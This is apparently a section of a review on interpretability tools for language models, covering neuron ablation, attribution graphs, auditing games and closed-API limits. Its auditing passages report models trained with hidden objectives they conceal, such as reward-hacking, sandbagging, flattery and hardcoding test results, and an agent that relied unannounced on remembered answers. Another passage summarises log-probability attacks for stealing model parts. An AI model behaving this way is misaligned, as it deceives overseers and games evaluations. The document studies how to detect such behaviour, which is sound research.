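The gain is evidence that some of these neurons contributed to the error, but much weaker evidence that the Bible had anything to do with it, because "Bible" only describes when the neurons respond. Neurons that respond to chapter and verse numbers may also respond to section numbers and software versions. Switching them off could help because it stops the model from comparing the parts before and after a dot separately, which is unrelated to religion.

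Monitor chooses which neurons to show using a score that *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) reconstructs from the tool's code. The score is the neuron's value divided by an extreme value for that neuron, which it exceeds on only about one token in 100,000. A neuron with a value of 0.18 and an extreme of 0.2 scores 0.9, while one with a value of 5 and an extreme of 10 scores 0.5, even though the second may write far more into the residual stream. A high score means the activity is unusual for that neuron, which is useful for noticing something odd but does not measure the neuron's influence on the answer.

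Any test of the explanation needs a demanding control, such as switching off neurons that are just as active on the prompt but have unrelated descriptions. Switching off an equal number of random neurons is too easy a comparison, because most neurons matter little. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) removed random neurons from this same Llama model and had to remove nearly 10% of them before the model's accuracy on all four benchmarks fell to zero.

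Ablation evidence about arithmetic can be stronger than this. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes a study of addition in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where setting just 28 neurons in layer 18 to zero lowered accuracy from 94.6% to 23.6%. The researchers also worked out what the neurons compute, which gives others an account they can check. The neurons' values repeat at regular intervals as the numbers grow, and those that repeat every 10, for example, track the last digit.

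### Later evidence on 9.8 and 9.11

Sandoval studied the same error in the same model and reports that it depends on the prompt format. The model was wrong when the question was in the form "Q: … A:" or in the official chat format, and right when the question was simply followed by "Answer:". If he is right, the numbers alone can't explain the error, since the digits are identical in all three formats.

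Sandoval then copied the output of the attention heads in layer 10 from a correct run into a wrong one, which repaired the answer. Copying it from the wrong run into the correct one produced the error. Doing the same in layer 9 or 11 had no such effect. He concludes that the cause lies in the even-numbered heads of layer 10, any eight of which were enough to repair the answer.

These claims are hard to trust. The main text says the "Q: … A:" format always fails, but the appendix lists it as the one that reliably works. One passage says the repair needs all 32 heads of the layer, but another says eight are enough. The thousand trials behind the main results used one prompt at temperature zero. The model should produce the same output every time under those conditions, so the trials amount to little more than a single observation.

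Sandoval also used Monitor's code to look for neurons that respond to "9.11". He selected eight whose values were higher in the failing format and shifted them towards their values in the working one, but this never corrected the answer. This does not refute Transluce's result, because these were not the Bible-verse neurons that Transluce ablated, and he did not repeat that ablation.

Other researchers explain such errors without appealing to unrelated concepts. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes them to the tokenizer, which often splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9", so the model compares the last tokens and finds 11 larger than 9. *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (Levy and Geva, 2024) argues that models represent a number digit by digit instead of as a quantity. When Llama 3 8B compared whole numbers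 that differed in a single digit, it was wrong in 3% to 8% of cases, depending on which digit differed.

Sandoval's small test of other numbers fits none of these explanations well. In all five of his pairs, the number with more decimals is the smaller one, as with 9.11. If the model compared the last tokens, or read the numbers as Bible references, it should fail on all five. In the "Q: … A:" format, it got three pairs right (8.7 and 8.12, 7.85 and 7.9, 3.4 and 3.25) and two wrong (9.8 and 9.11, 10.9 and 10.11). An association with September 11 could explain the error on 9.11 but hardly the one on 10.11. Each result comes from one wording in an unreliable paper, but repeating the test would take minutes in any interactive tool.

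The order of the numbers needs checking as well. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that two older models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, ignored the values in some comparisons and gave the second number, which would be the wrong answer for "9.8 or 9.11". It also found that classifiers trained on the models' activations compared numbers much more accurately than the models did in their answers. The activations can therefore contain the right information even when the answer is wrong, which would mean that the model fails to use it.

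The Bible-verse explanation therefore remains a reasonable hypothesis that nobody has tested properly. Testing it would mean repeating the ablation on many pairs of numbers, in both orders and in the format where the model succeeds, and ablating other equally active neurons as a control.

### Attribution graphs

Ablating components one at a time gives a list of parts but doesn't show how they connect. Attribution graphs are meant to show the route from the prompt to the chosen token. Anthropic published the method in 2025, and Neuronpedia hosts Circuit Tracer, a version for open models by Hanna and Piotrowski of the Anthropic Fellows programme. Users type a prompt and get a graph whose nodes are tokens, features and possible outputs. They can hide weak nodes, group related features and name the groups.

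The graph describes a substitute for the model. The program replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to produce the same output from a small number of active features. The imitation is imperfect, so the program records the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's and adds it back as an error node. On this one prompt, the substitute then gives exactly the original model's output. The program also holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed at their values from the original run. With those fixed, the input to any feature t is a plain sum, apart from a constant:

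input(t) = Σ over sources s of a_s × w_s→t

Here a_s is the strength of source s, and w_s→t is the weight of its connection to t. Each product is one line in the graph.

One of Anthropic's examples is "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model continues with "Austin". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" has an input of 4.0, of which 2.4 comes from features for Texas, 0.8 from features for capitals and 0.8 from error nodes. The error nodes' share, a fifth of the input, is unexplained. Error nodes have no description and no incoming lines, so a reader can't trace that share further back, even if it was decisive.

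A transcoder could also produce the right output through a different computation from the MLP it replaces. The comparison of transcoders and MLPs suggests that the two are often close, since many transcoder features correspond to single neurons. For the 28 addition neurons, it found that the most relevant features were mostly of this kind. This result is reassuring for addition in one layer, but it does not validate a whole graph.

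Because attention is fixed, a graph can show that information moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why a head moved it there. Neuronpedia lists a newer version of circuit tracing, from the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University, that includes interpretable attention.

Editing a graph changes only the graph, not the model. To test the graph, the researcher has to change the features' contributions in the original model and let attention respond. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, their model answered "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model identifies the state as an intermediate step, much as the swap of "spider" for "ant" supported the claim that it identifies the animal.

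Anthropic's researchers said that the graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They were judging their own method, and they noted that even the successful cases covered only a small part of what the model was doing. A user who generates one graph for one puzzling token will therefore probably not get a satisfying insight from it.

### What current tools let a user change

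Transformer Debugger ran GPT-2, whereas newer tools work with much larger open models by running them on remote computers. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded computing service in the United States, opened its Workbench to the public in October 2025. NDIF (2025) advertised it as a way to look inside a model with 405 billion parameters without writing code. Workbench belongs to a family of tools built on NNsight, a package that can record and change any activation. The service's description, *NDIF*, presents Workbench as suited to quick exploration and teaching. In May 2026, *Edu logit lens* (skysneakers, 2026) proposed adding introductory pages on the logit lens and on interventions.

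*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler et al., 2026) presents a tool that can also change the model's weights. For each layer, it lists the ten MLP neurons with the highest values. The user can set one to zero or raise it to the highest value in the layer, and see how the output changes. Other controls apply published methods for rewriting a fact in the weights. These edits affect every later prompt, while an ablation affects only the current run.

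In one demonstration, Benz and colleagues edited GPT2-XL to place Elon Musk's birth in Germany instead of South Africa. The edited model completed the sentence as intended, but the logit lens showed "Germany" as the top token already at layer 24, whereas before the edit no sign of South Africa appeared among the top ten tokens until layer 39. They take this as a sign that the model processes the inserted fact differently from facts it learned in training.

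They also tested causal tracing, a form of activation patching that researchers use to choose which layer to edit. It disrupts the model's processing of the subject, then restores one activation at a time to see which brings the answer back. For three sentences about the Eiffel Tower with the answer Paris, it picked out layers 16, 12 and 20. For two almost identical sentences about the Space Needle, it picked out layers 18 and 14. These are only five prompts, but they show that claiming where a model stores a fact after tracing one sentence is risky.

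PatchLens lets the user make only a single change, copying one activation from one prompt to the same layer of another. The user does this by dragging a cell of the lens display from one grid to the other. Lincroft and colleagues considered allowing several patches at once but decided against it to keep the idea clear for beginners.

A study of 61 people without a background in AI compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a visual guide to how these models are built. PatchLens users correctly answered an average of 7.44 of 13 questions about text generation, compared with 8.66 for the Transformer Explainer group. The difference could be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers to 0.34 more). PatchLens users experimented far more, with 21 of the 32 writing at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one of 29 in the other group. They also reported slightly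 less mental effort, though 35% mentioned trouble operating the interface, compared with 10% of the other group.

The questions tested general knowledge, so the study cannot show whether patching helped anyone explain a particular token. Lincroft and colleagues did ask participants whether they could explain why a model gave one response rather than another. Confidence rose for more people in the PatchLens group, but the difference could again have been due to chance. PatchLens users also rated their understanding of the material slightly higher than the other group did (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5), although they had answered fewer questions correctly (57% against 67%).

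## Do the tools make investigators faster or more accurate?

The main argument for interactive tools is that they are fast. A researcher can try an idea, see that it fails and move on within a minute. People who do this work base the argument on their experience. Trials that check whether the tools lead to correct explanations have had more mixed results, and several explanations that looked convincing on screen have failed later tests.

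### Explore first, test afterwards

In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda splits a project into choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses and writing up the results. Researchers often don't yet know which questions to ask while exploring, so he advises them to run many experiments, plot the data in different ways, move fast and keep asking themselves, "am I getting enough information per unit time?" He calls fast feedback and flexible tools "absolutely crucial" at this stage. Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they expect to have a clear hypothesis while still exploring.

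Waiting time limits how much a researcher can try. Someone who waits ten seconds for each reading can take at most 360 an hour, while someone who waits ten minutes can take six. But Nanda's evidence is his own experience of supervising more than twenty papers, which he calls subjective. He does not compare researchers who have such tools with those who don't.

In *My Research Process* (2025), he also warns that many research insights are false by default and that staying sceptical takes active effort, so he doesn't treat what people find during exploration as established. So his argument is that quick tools help people find hypotheses worth testing. The experiments with coloured text aren't evidence for or against this, because their readers and programmers were judging finished text and had no model to investigate.

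### Hidden behaviours as a test

An investigator's accuracy is hard to score because nobody knows the true explanation of most odd answers. Auditing games get around this by having one group train a model to have a hidden behaviour, which another group then tries to find.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues held such a game with teams of people in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They had given a model the objective of exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored and trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the objective.

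The game shows that people can uncover an objective that a model has learned to hide. It is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, because three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. It also doesn't show which tool helped the teams succeed. Measuring a tool's effect would require many teams with the tool and many without it, and no team could play again after learning the answer.

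*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which investigators tried to identify models that deliberately do badly on tests. The game had ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate a detection rate. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the investigators could not identify these models from prompts and replies alone. Some methods worked once the investigators knew which models were underperforming, but the paper cautions that this is not strong evidence they would have worked beforehand. The same caution applies to demonstrations in which researchers look for a concept they already expect, such as "spider" in the question about legs.

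### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can start over as often as the researchers like. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic employees.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and set its instructions, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. Each tool had 16 runs on each of the 56 models, for a total of 896.

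Three of the tools changed only what the model was asked to continue. The agent could prefill the start of the model's reply, have the model continue plain text outside the chat format, or have it write the user's next message. Each tool also had an expanded version, in which a helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them all and gave the agent the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
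|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, plain-text continuation or user messages, written by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| User messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Plain-text continuation, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

An agent that wrote its own prefills did no better than one that could only chat. The helper model also used prefills but raised success by about 16 percentage points, which suggests that varied inputs matter more than the ability to prefill. People using a branching editor usually try one prefill at a time, as the agent did. If the result carries over to people, an editor that proposes and runs fifty different openings could help them more than one that speeds up individual edits.

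The agent had five tools for accessing the model's activations: a logit lens, a sparse autoencoder, an "activation oracle" (a separate model that describes activations in words) and two kinds of steering, which adds a chosen direction to the activations. How useful the tools were depended on how the researchers had trained the models.

Half of the models had learned their behaviour from invented documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained them not to confess. The milder training used only examples of evasive answers, while the stricter training also penalised confessing. With the milder training, the internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents, but the rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned from conversations. With the stricter training, the tools lowered success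 by 3.5 points for models that had learned from documents and 3.8 points for those that had learned from conversations.

Each of these four groups has 14 models, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. The logit lens and the sparse autoencoder helped little in any group, and honesty steering made results worse in all four. The activation oracle and the other form of steering each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

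The best text-based tools also had limits. Plain-text continuation with a helper model found the behaviour in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. That format resembles how these models were trained, which probably made the behaviour easier to draw out. On the models trained on conversations that also had the stricter training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

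Every run had the same budget, so these figures measure accuracy for a fixed amount of effort rather than time saved. The scoring is also lenient, because an agent with nine wrong guesses and one right one counts as successful.

It is unclear how well the results apply to a person explaining a strange answer from an ordinary model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted the behaviours with narrow extra training, which may leave unusually clear traces in the activations and so make the internal tools' task easier than it would be with natural behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures tools by how much they improve an agent's predictions, also warns that gains on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. The investigator was a small model by the standards of 2026, and it read lists of features as text instead of exploring a display. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*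 judged in December 2025 that people were still better at detection than automated agents.

### Evidence that the agent did not use

In some cases, the internal tools clearly helped. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the sparse autoencoder, where features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and in 15 when using prefilling with a helper model.

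The same autoencoder also produced a relevant clue about a model that cheated at programming problems by writing the expected test results straight into its code. The clue was a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked how the model handled test cases. The clue would have been useful to someone who already suspected cheating, but a feature about programming fits many other hypotheses, so an investigator would still have had to think of cheating independently.

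Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence on its own without making the investigator more successful. The gap exists partly because agents neglected their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never used it. When agents had prefilling, they often started the reply with words the model would probably have written anyway. Such a prefill can't reveal much, for the same reason that a token with a probability of 0.99 can hardly change an outcome.

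Tools also led agents away from methods that worked. Petri's transcripts helped the agent find some behaviours, such as a tendency to agree with users' mistakes, which it found in 41 of 64 runs with the transcripts and 17 without them. But it found a strong concern for animal welfare in 37 runs with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often, and half of these agents used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering misled agents more directly by making models claim faults they did not have, which the agents then investigated.

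The choice of agent surely affects the size of the gap, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help. But people face a similar problem with a screen full of features or tokens. Reading it takes time they could spend asking the model questions, and the most striking item may be unrelated to the behaviour they are trying to explain.

### One neuron, three meanings

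An explanation can also fail after an investigator has found and accepted it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case. The researchers wanted to know what single neurons represented in the final layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. They ran a large collection of sentences through the model and, for each neuron, read the ten that gave it the highest values. OpenAI and Transluce later based their neuron descriptions on similar lists of passages.

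Anyone who searched only one collection of text could have settled on a clear but wrong description of neuron 221. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most strongly included ones asking what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears meant, so the neuron seemed to respond to questions about songs. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences were about events on particular dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they were about characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

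To find out how common this was, six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which collection it came from but not whether its sentences were random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Both saw a pattern | Only one saw a pattern | Neither did |
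|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The sentences in the first two rows did have something in common. But random directions produced such patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is no evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit of the model. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns mostly to how BERT places similar sentences close together, which means the sentences furthest along any direction are often near one another. A neuron's apparent meaning changed between text collections because the collections occupy different regions of BERT's representation space. On average, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

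Annotators also made errors. At least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (52%). Some people also saw many more patterns than others. One found 23 in 40 sets, while another found 40 in 25, often seeing more than one in the same set.

The neurons did have some meaning. For about 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's value rose, in all four collections. Chance alone would produce almost no such pairs. The top ten sentences were a poor way to find these relationships because they come from one extreme of the neuron's range and usually have several things in common.

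### Findings in a network that had learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some were bound to look responsive by chance.

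*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with a version of BERT that had random weights and so had learned nothing about film reviews. When the network processed 300 sentences from reviews, the analysis still produced a grid of its layers and main directions of variation, with cells coloured where the activations correlated with whether the review was positive. A viewer could have concluded that the network represented sentiment in those places. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple tests and notes that these weak correlations would probably not survive it.

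The correction doesn't solve a second problem. Researchers often train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property such as sentiment from the activations. If it does much better than guessing, they may conclude that the model has worked the property out. The paper trained such probes on every layer of the normal, trained BERT, and all of them clearly beat guessing. It then trained the same probes on 100 copies of the network with random weights. The test compares the trained network with these copies:

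p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) ÷ (number of random copies + 1)

On sentiment, this test could not distinguish any layer of the trained network from the random ones. Probes can work on a random network because it still turns different words into different vectors, and some of that difference remains after the random layers. A probe can learn from its training examples which vectors tend to appear in positive reviews. Its success then shows only that the words are still recognisable, not that the network has computed the sentiment.

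The results were different for other properties. For parts of speech, the middle layers of the trained network beat the random ones, but by much less than they beat guessing. For the locations of named places, the paper compared Pythia-160M, a small open model, with a copy that kept the learned word vectors but had random layers above them. The word vectors alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The trained layers improved on this slightly and the random ones made it worse, so by the last layers the trained model was clearly ahead. Besides rejecting findings, the comparison therefore separates what a model computes from what was already in its input.

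### An agent that already knew the answer

A newer kind of failure arises when AI agents run the experiments themselves. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.1 a logit lens, activation patching and a view of attention patterns. For each of six tasks, the agent had to explain what particular attention heads and MLPs did. It proposed hypotheses, wrote new prompts to test them and revised its account, much as a person would in an interactive session. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with those human experts had published.

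The agent's results looked competitive with the experts'. One task used the Mary and John sentence from the Transformer Debugger demonstration, which researchers have studied closely in GPT-2 small. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about this task, without running any experiments, it listed heads by layer and number and gave their published roles. Its agreement with the experts therefore doesn't prove that it worked anything out from the experiments.

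The agent never mentioned that it recognised the task, most of its explanations avoided the original paper's vocabulary, and its answers contained mistakes, so a reader of the transcripts would have seen a careful investigation.

To find out whether the agent used the experimental results at all, the researchers mixed them with a randomly shuffled version:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

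Accuracy hardly changed while α was at or below 0.7 but fell sharply above that, so the agent did depend on the results to some extent. The test can't show whether accuracy held steady at lower noise levels because the agent relied on memory or because it could still make out the real pattern in the noisy data.

Letting the agent design its own experiments didn't consistently help either. A simpler system, which showed Claude one fixed batch of results and asked for an explanation, did about as well across the six tasks. This is only weak evidence against interactive investigation, because Claude may have remembered or been able to guess many of the answers, in which case neither system had much need of new experiments.

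The published explanations were not always right. One study had labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments didn't show this consistently, so Haklay and colleagues tested the head on 150 examples from a large text collection. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. An agent would have scored better by repeating the published label than by reporting what it saw.

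They therefore tried a check that needs no expert. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should leave the model's output almost unchanged. The researchers swapped the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to and, separately, the weights that determine what it outputs, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. They then scored each grouping of heads from −1 to 1. A high score means heads in the same group are more interchangeable than heads in different groups.

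Across five tasks, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07, and random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent found some real structure, but usually less than the experts. The scores measure only the grouping, so a coherent group could still have the wrong description.

### What searching by eye costs

Suppose that a display gives a striking but meaningless reading 5% of the time. In 100 independent readings, a researcher should expect 100 × 0.05 = 5 false alarms. The probability of at least one is

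1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

At 360 readings an hour, the expected number is 18 false alarms an hour.

Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so a lens's readings from them are not independent. False alarms still average five in 100, but they tend to appear in groups. A word that stands out in six adjacent cells looks more convincing than one that stands out in a single cell, but all six may result from the same accident. The false-alarm rate may also be higher than 5% for judgements by eye, since both annotators in the BERT study saw a pattern in 14% of the random sets.

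False alarms matter more when fewer of the readings reflect something real. The table is based on an assumed 80% detection rate and 5% false-alarm rate, both for the display and for a later test on new data.

| Out of 100 readings | 10 are real | 2 are real |
|---|---|---|
| True leads | 8 | 1.6 |
| False leads | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Share of leads that are false | 36% | 75% |
| Share still false after passing one new test | 3% | 16% |

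If a faster tool doubles the number of readings, it doubles both the true and the false leads, so these shares stay the same. Nanda's advice to explore quickly is therefore sound only if investigators also follow his advice to test afterwards, and faster tools give them more leads to test.

### Turning a lead into a finding

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical demands because that work is meant to produce hypotheses. A researcher can click around freely until something looks interesting, but should then test it separately. The easiest way to keep the test separate is to write down a prediction before running it.

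A useful prediction names the component, the kind of text and the result that would count against it. For the supposed previous-token head, the prediction might be that the previous token gets the most attention in at least 80% of new passages. The observed figure was 42%, with a standard error of four percentage points, so that prediction clearly failed. Someone without a written prediction could conclude from the same figure that the head attends to the previous token "in some contexts". That may be true, but it is a new hypothesis and needs to be tested on new passages.

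Choosing one reading in advance also greatly reduces the number of random networks the test needs. A researcher who picks the best of 100 readings should divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by 100, which gives 0.0005. The lowest possible p-value in the test is 1 ÷ (number of random copies + 1), so getting below 0.0005 takes 2,000 copies. A researcher who names a single reading beforehand can keep the threshold at 0.05, which takes only 20.

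The new prompts should come from a different source than the ones that suggested the pattern. More Quora questions would probably have confirmed that neuron 221 responds to questions about songs, because the pattern was stable within that collection and failed only on a different kind of text. The number of new prompts also matters. If a pattern holds on all of 30 new prompts, its failure rate on text of that kind is probably below 10%, whereas three successes are compatible with a pattern that fails more than half the time.

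A baseline shows what the display would look like if there were nothing to find. For a neuron, the researcher can compare the top sentences with those for a random direction. For a probe, the researcher can compare the results with those from an untrained network or shuffled labels. Some of these checks are fast enough for an interactive session, since randomly rotating the activations at one layer takes at most one run of the model. The researcher should also judge the real and random lists in mixed order without knowing which is which, as the BERT annotators did.

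A pattern that passes all these tests may still play no part in the answer, as with the word "Spanish" when Claude continued a Spanish passage. To show that the model uses the pattern, the researcher has to change the activations, or the text if the hypothesis is about wording. Changes to the text need the same control runs as handwritten edits.

Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. A network copies its single input, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still correct, which suggests that A produces it. Switching off A suggests the same about B. Both explanations fit perfectly and are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them.

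Setting the nodes to other values shows which explanation is right. When the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, which rules out an explanation involving only B. The same test on B rules out an explanation involving only A. In a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations, so a researcher should try adding a component's signal as well as removing it.

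Researchers also disagree about how far to trust interventions on a single direction or a small group of directions. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that patching such a subspace can change the answer by activating a pathway the model does not normally use, creating the illusion that researchers have found the one it does use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this definition counts even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. The dispute gives researchers a reason to write down what an intervention should leave unchanged as well as what it should change. For example, the swap of France for China would fail a check that the capital of Germany stays the same.

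## What closed models no longer show

A researcher can use most of these tools only if the model's owner allows it. A token-probability view needs log-probabilities, a branching editor often needs prefill as well, and sentence-by-sentence resampling needs the full text of the model's reasoning. By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic withheld most of this from users of their strongest models.

### What the interfaces return

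OpenAI lets developers set how much a model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, they can request log-probabilities only if they set this reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna accept that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so outsiders can't get token probabilities from those two at all. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also reject "none", according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. The restriction goes back at least to 2025, when Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, listed log-probabilities as unsupported for the reasoning models of that time.

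The log-probability feature may not work reliably even with reasoning off. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested several models in that setting. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned the log-probability of the token they generated, but requests for two or more alternatives failed with a server error. These are users' tests of older models, but they are a good reason to try the feature before designing an experiment around it.

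Anthropic has moved away from prefill. In 2025, it still recommended prefill as a "powerful technique", though only with extended thinking switched off. In the Claude Haiku 5.5 entry of its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Anthropic warns developers that a prefill or a temperature setting can now return an error. LiteLLM, which makes software for sending requests to many companies' models, lists the same errors for Claude Fable 5.1.

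The evidence on log-probabilities from Claude and Gemini is second-hand. Hsiao reports that Claude has never returned them and that Gemini did at version 2.5 Pro but not at 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt described the same change to Gemini in a post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, and asked whether it was a bug. Someone replied that it was intended behaviour for all "3.X models". The withdrawal was therefore probably deliberate, but a forum reply is not official documentation.

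Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) made the only broad measurement of log-probability access, in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the letter "x" to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to models from more than 60 providers. Each endpoint is one model served by one provider. Of the 710 that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities on request, including all the available xAI models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models. Several providers may serve the same open model, so the figure is not a share of models. It also predates the GPT-6 family.

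Some earlier experiments therefore can't be repeated on current flagships. Berry compared token probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro apparently doesn't either. Bigelow and colleagues mapped the forks in GPT-3.5's answers using a version that continued plain text. OpenAI offered plain-text continuation through its Completions endpoint, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists as unsupported.

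### Reasoning that nobody outside can edit

OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output but doesn't return their text. Developers see only the token count, and can get an encrypted copy of the reasoning to send back with the next request. For Haiku 5.5, Anthropic returns no thinking text unless the developer asks for a summary. A summary is of little use for resampling, because editing it doesn't change the original reasoning that led to the model's answer.

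Branching a conversation has become harder too. If a researcher edits an earlier message to Claude Fable 5.2 and then sends back an encoded block of thinking from a later turn, the request fails. Leaving out the block should avoid the error, but then the model continues without its earlier reasoning, so the researcher has changed two things at once. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have to remove the block from the unedited conversation as well.

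Some of OpenAI's models allow one coarse test of hidden reasoning. With GPT-5.6 models and GPT-6.1 Sol, developers can choose whether the model receives its reasoning from earlier turns. A researcher could run the same conversation many times with each setting and compare the answers. A difference would show that the earlier reasoning as a whole influenced the next answer, but not which step mattered.

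### Lists that stop at twenty

Interfaces that do return log-probabilities usually cut off the list. In the OpenRouter test, Chauvin and colleagues got five candidates per token from Fireworks and Azure, eight from xAI and 20 from the other providers. A token missing from a list of k candidates can't be more probable than the last one listed, or than all the missing probability together:

p_missing ≤ min( p_k, 1 − Σ listed p )

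Suppose the least likely of the 20 listed tokens has a probability of 0.005. Any unlisted token then has a probability of at most 0.005, so it is unlikely to come next. But an edit could raise a token's probability from 0.000001 to 0.001, a thousandfold increase, without the token appearing in the list before or after the edit. Someone using these lists to look for rare behaviour would miss the change.

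The entropy also becomes uncertain. In this example, the missing 0.10 adds least if it belongs to 20 tokens at 0.005 each, and most if it is spread evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. With about 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, that gives

0.10 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.005) = 0.76 bits, and 0.10 × log₂(1 ÷ 0.000001) = 1.99 bits

A tool that rescales the listed probabilities to add up to 1 would hide this range of more than a bit.

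The cut-off hardly matters for questions with a fixed set of short answers, as Gulati and Wunder found when models judged their own maths solutions with "yes" or "no". Removing the probabilities altogether mattered much more. Using only the written verdict lowered the AUC for telling correct solutions from wrong ones by 0.15 to 0.29 in all six tests.

Repeating the question would recover little of this loss, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.99, it takes about 300 runs on that one solution to have a 95% chance of getting even one "no".

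### Why companies restrict access

Log-probabilities can reveal things about a model that its owner wants to keep secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could recover part of a commercial model through its public interface. A model may produce 100,000 logits for each position, but it computes them all from one final vector of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The logits from different prompts are therefore related, and an outsider with enough of them can work out the vector's length. Chauvin and colleagues recount that this line of work also recovered the matrix that turns the vector into logits, though this is only the model's last step and the rest stayed secret. Other researchers used log-probabilities to reconstruct a prompt from the model's output, which would worry companies that keep their instructions to the model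 confidential.

These attacks give companies a motive to withhold log-probabilities, but they don't show why Google or OpenAI withdrew them from particular models. Another reason to withhold them is that they are less useful when the model's reasoning is hidden. The token probabilities of a final answer depend on the reasoning before it, so a reader who can't see that reasoning could easily mistake them for the model's overall confidence.

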